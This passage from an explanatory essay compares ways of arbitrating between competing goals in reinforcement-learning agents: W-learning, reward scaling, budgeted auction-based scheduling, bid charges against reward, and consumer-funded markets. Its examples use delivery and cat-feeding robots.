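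W-learning can mismeasure an agent's losses because a Q-value assumes that the agent will control every later step. The agent may win this step, lose the next, and never reach the reward it was competing for. Humphrys expects this to matter less as a reward gets closer, because the agent's possible loss grows and so does its weight.

### The exchange rate between goals

If all of Parcel's rewards are multiplied by four, its Q-values at the junction become 40 and 32. Its loss becomes 8, which is more than Charger's 6, so the robot goes left. If Parcel were alone in the robot, it would behave as before, since it still ranks every action in the same order. But when it competes with Charger, the size of its rewards determines how often it wins.

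Humphrys left the rewards unscaled on purpose, so that a designer could set each agent's strength by changing the size of its rewards. A penalty of 10 for seeing a predator makes a strong predator-avoiding agent, and a penalty of 0.1 makes a weak one with the same logic. Putting every agent's losses on a standard scale would remove this control. After a reward is changed, though, the agents have to compete again from the beginning, because a stronger agent may take over some states and change what all the others stand to lose.

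For the house robot, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to choose reward sizes for eight agents. The best combination gave 0.93 to the agent that picks up dirt, 0.67 to the one that puts out fires and 0.01 to the one that returns to the plug. The agents never received a common reward, but the search scored each combination by how well the whole robot did, and this determined how much each agent's reward counted relative to the others'. On that measure, the best W-learning robot found this way scored 13.4 per 100 steps, while a robot whose agents bid their Q-values scored 15.3 after a separate search. Humphrys thought this simulated world was too simple to show the advantage of bidding losses, as W-learning agents do.

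A second-price auction doesn't determine the exchange rate either. At the original junction, Charger would bid its loss of 6, win, and pay 2. After the rescaling, Parcel would bid 8, win, and pay 6. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant applies to both auctions, but it only compares the price with what control is worth to the same bidder. It doesn't establish whether one unit of Parcel's reward matters as much as one unit of Charger's. Chang and colleagues didn't need an exchange rate, because their agents all measure their valuations in the same reward.

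Humphrys relates this to the economists' distinction between ordinal utility, which only ranks options, and cardinal utility, which also measures how far apart they are. A single Q-learner needs only a ranking to choose its action, whereas W-learning needs the distances. But even exact distances for each agent don't determine how to convert one agent's units into another's.

### Giving each goal a budget

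*Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) avoids comparing rewards by giving each objective a budget. The robot either achieves an objective, such as reaching a target, or doesn't. Two agents, one for each objective, have budgets that add up to 1. At each step both bid, and the higher bidder chooses the action and pays its bid to the other.

One of their small graphs works as a map for the delivery robot, which makes two turns and then stops:

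| First turn | Second turn | Finds a charger | Finds the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | No |
| Left | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Left | No | Yes |
| Right | Right | Yes | No |

At each position, an agent has a threshold, and it can guarantee its objective with any budget above that threshold. The threshold is 0 where the agent has already succeeded and 1 where success is impossible. Anywhere else, it is the average of the lowest and highest thresholds among the next positions. Charger's threshold is 0 after a left turn and 1/2 after a right turn, so it is 1/4 at the start. Parcel's threshold is 1/2 after either turn, so it is 1/2 at the start.

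Suppose Charger starts with 0.3 and Parcel with 0.7. Charger bids 0.25 for the first turn. If Charger wins, it goes left and is certain to find a charger. If it loses, Parcel pays it at least 0.25, so Charger has at least 0.55 and can outbid Parcel for the second turn. Parcel doesn't care about the first turn and bids nothing, so Charger wins and pays Parcel 0.25. Parcel then has 0.95, buys the second turn and goes right, and the robot finds both the charger and the parcel.

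Avni and colleagues prove that two agents can both have such guarantees exactly when their thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 3/4. Each guarantee holds whatever the other agent does with its money, so it doesn't depend on truthful bidding or on reaching an equilibrium. A designer can build the agents separately and replace one without changing the other, as long as the thresholds still add up to less than 1. On a grid with obstacles, the method worked for two targets with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.125. When one target moved, its threshold rose to 0.875, which brought the sum to exactly 1, and the method failed.

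Each agent needs a starting budget above its threshold. If Charger has only 0.2, a hostile rival can pay 0.21 to turn right. The rival then has 0.59 against Charger's 0.41, so it can buy the second turn too and go left, away from the charger.

If the winner's payment left the economy instead of going to the loser, Charger would need more than a third of the money instead of more than a quarter. With 0.3, for example, it could lose the first turn to a bid of 0.31 and receive nothing, and its rival would still have 0.39, enough to outbid it again. If the winner paid the losing bid instead of its own, Charger would still need more than a quarter, as long as the loser received the payment.

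A weaker guarantee is sometimes available when the sum of the thresholds is too high. Suppose the room reached by two left turns has no charger, so it is useless to both agents. Each threshold rises to 1/2, for a sum of 1, because each agent must guard against a rival that would enter the empty room just to block it. If each agent can assume the other never throws away its own chance of success, both can ignore that room, and their thresholds fall to 1/4. Avni and colleagues show that under this assumption a compatible pair always exists, provided that some path achieves both objectives and no position has more than two exits.

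When there are three agents, what one can achieve with its budget depends on how the other two divide theirs. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) gives an example with 11 coins, in which the first agent has 3 and must win one of two auctions. The other two agents work together. The winner of each auction splits its payment equally between the two agents that lost.

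- If the rivals have 4 coins each, one of them bids 4 and wins. The first agent then has 5, but the other rival has 6 and wins the second auction.
- If one rival has all 8 coins, it can win the first auction with a bid of 4. The first agent then has 5 and the rivals have 4 and 2, so the first agent wins the second auction.

Three coins are therefore enough in only one of the two cases, although the rivals have the same total in both. Avni and Murra prove that when bids are whole numbers and the orders for breaking ties and rounding payments are fixed, either an agent (or group of agents) can guarantee its objective or the others can prevent it. But working out which of these holds is computationally hard, even when the budgets are small.

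### Earned wealth and assigned budgets

Budgets in auction-based scheduling limit bids just as wealth does in the Hayek machine. But a Hayek agent has to earn its wealth, so its wealth is some evidence that it has been useful. An agent pursuing a goal that isn't rewarded goes broke. In auction-based scheduling the budget is assigned and is no evidence of usefulness, so an agent with a pointless objective can keep its share of control indefinitely.

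The same arrangement can protect a goal that matters only occasionally. In a bucket brigade, the rule that stops for obstacles runs out of money. With an assigned budget, it could collect the driving agent's bids while the road was clear and still have money to bid when an obstacle appeared.

Assigned budgets also make the scale of rewards irrelevant. Multiplying Parcel's rewards by four doesn't affect its threshold, which depends only on the map. The designer has to decide which goal is more important only when the total budget can't cover both thresholds. In that case, at most one agent can have more than its threshold, and the designer chooses which one by dividing the money.

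### Paying for bids out of reward

*Auction-Based Scheduling* needs a known map and objectives that are either met or missed. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* extends the idea to reinforcement learning and drops the budgets. In every auction, an agent can bid any amount up to a fixed maximum, and the winner controls the next few steps. The system subtracts a fraction ρ of an agent's bid from that agent's own reward, and no other agent receives the subtracted amount.

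An agent bids for something close to Humphrys's weight, the value of having control minus the value of losing it. W-learning agents calculate their weights by a fixed rule, but the auction's agents learn whichever bids earn them the most reward. They all learned to overbid when there was no charge, and they stopped competing when the charge was too large.

The charge can apply to the winner alone or to every bidder. If only the winner pays and the maximum bid is high enough, the agent with the most to gain wins in every equilibrium without random bids, provided that it leads by more than ρ. If everyone pays, and there are at least three agents, bids have to be random at equilibrium. The agent with the most to gain then wins with probability

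1 − (second-highest gain) / (2 × highest gain)

With gains of 10 and 8, that is only 60%.

The version in which everyone pays nevertheless did better in the main experiment. A robot on a 30-by-30 grid had to feed up to eight moving cats before they disappeared, and each cat had its own agent. The score was cats fed minus cats missed, averaged over ten training runs. It was 72.5 when every bidder paid and 49.4 when only the winner paid. A single policy trained on the total reward scored −14.2 at best, and a neural-network version of W-learning scored −10.3. The weights that W-learning learned gave only a faint signal, because losing control for a few steps makes little difference to each cat's agent in a long task. On two Atari games, the two payment rules did about equally well.

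The cat example doesn't test the exchange rate, because feeding any cat earns the same reward. The paper leaves combining different kinds of objectives for future work. Even with a common scale, this auction can favour the wrong goal. Suppose one cat's agent would lose 10 by not getting control, and three agents for cats in the opposite corner would lose 6 each. The single agent wins, although the other three would lose 18 in total. W-learning would make the same choice, because it also goes by the largest individual loss instead of the largest total.

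### Who pays the consumers?

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest another way to bring several goals into a market, which they think could help a system learn from people who disagree. "Consumers" replace the reward function by bidding for the states they find desirable. The agents would still pursue only money, but it would come from many buyers instead of one signal. If one person paid for deliveries and another for quiet, an agent could earn money from either.

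Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't say where the consumers get their money, though this largely determines whose goals the market serves. If people spend their own money, a rich person with a mild preference can outbid a poor person with a strong one. If they can spend without limit, their bids no longer show how much they want something, because nobody has to give up one thing to get another.

Equal allowances avoid both problems. Suppose two people each get 100 a week. The first spends 10 on each of ten deliveries, and the second saves everything for one quiet evening. The second can easily outbid the first that evening. With a limited allowance, people have to reveal what matters most to them, but the designer has still decided that everyone's wishes should count equally overall.

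Allowances also need a source. If they came from a fixed fund, the consumers would eventually spend it all on the agents and could buy nothing more. Issuing new money every week would let the consumers keep buying but increase the amount in circulation. A designer could instead pay the allowances from the taxes and rents that these economies already collect from their agents.

Consumers also share the states they buy, which gives them a reason to underbid. Suppose a clean room costs 10 to produce and is worth 6 to each of two people. It is worth producing, but neither will pay for it alone. If the market adds their bids together, each gains most by offering 4 while the other offers 6. But if both offer 4, the bids total only 8 and the room stays dirty.
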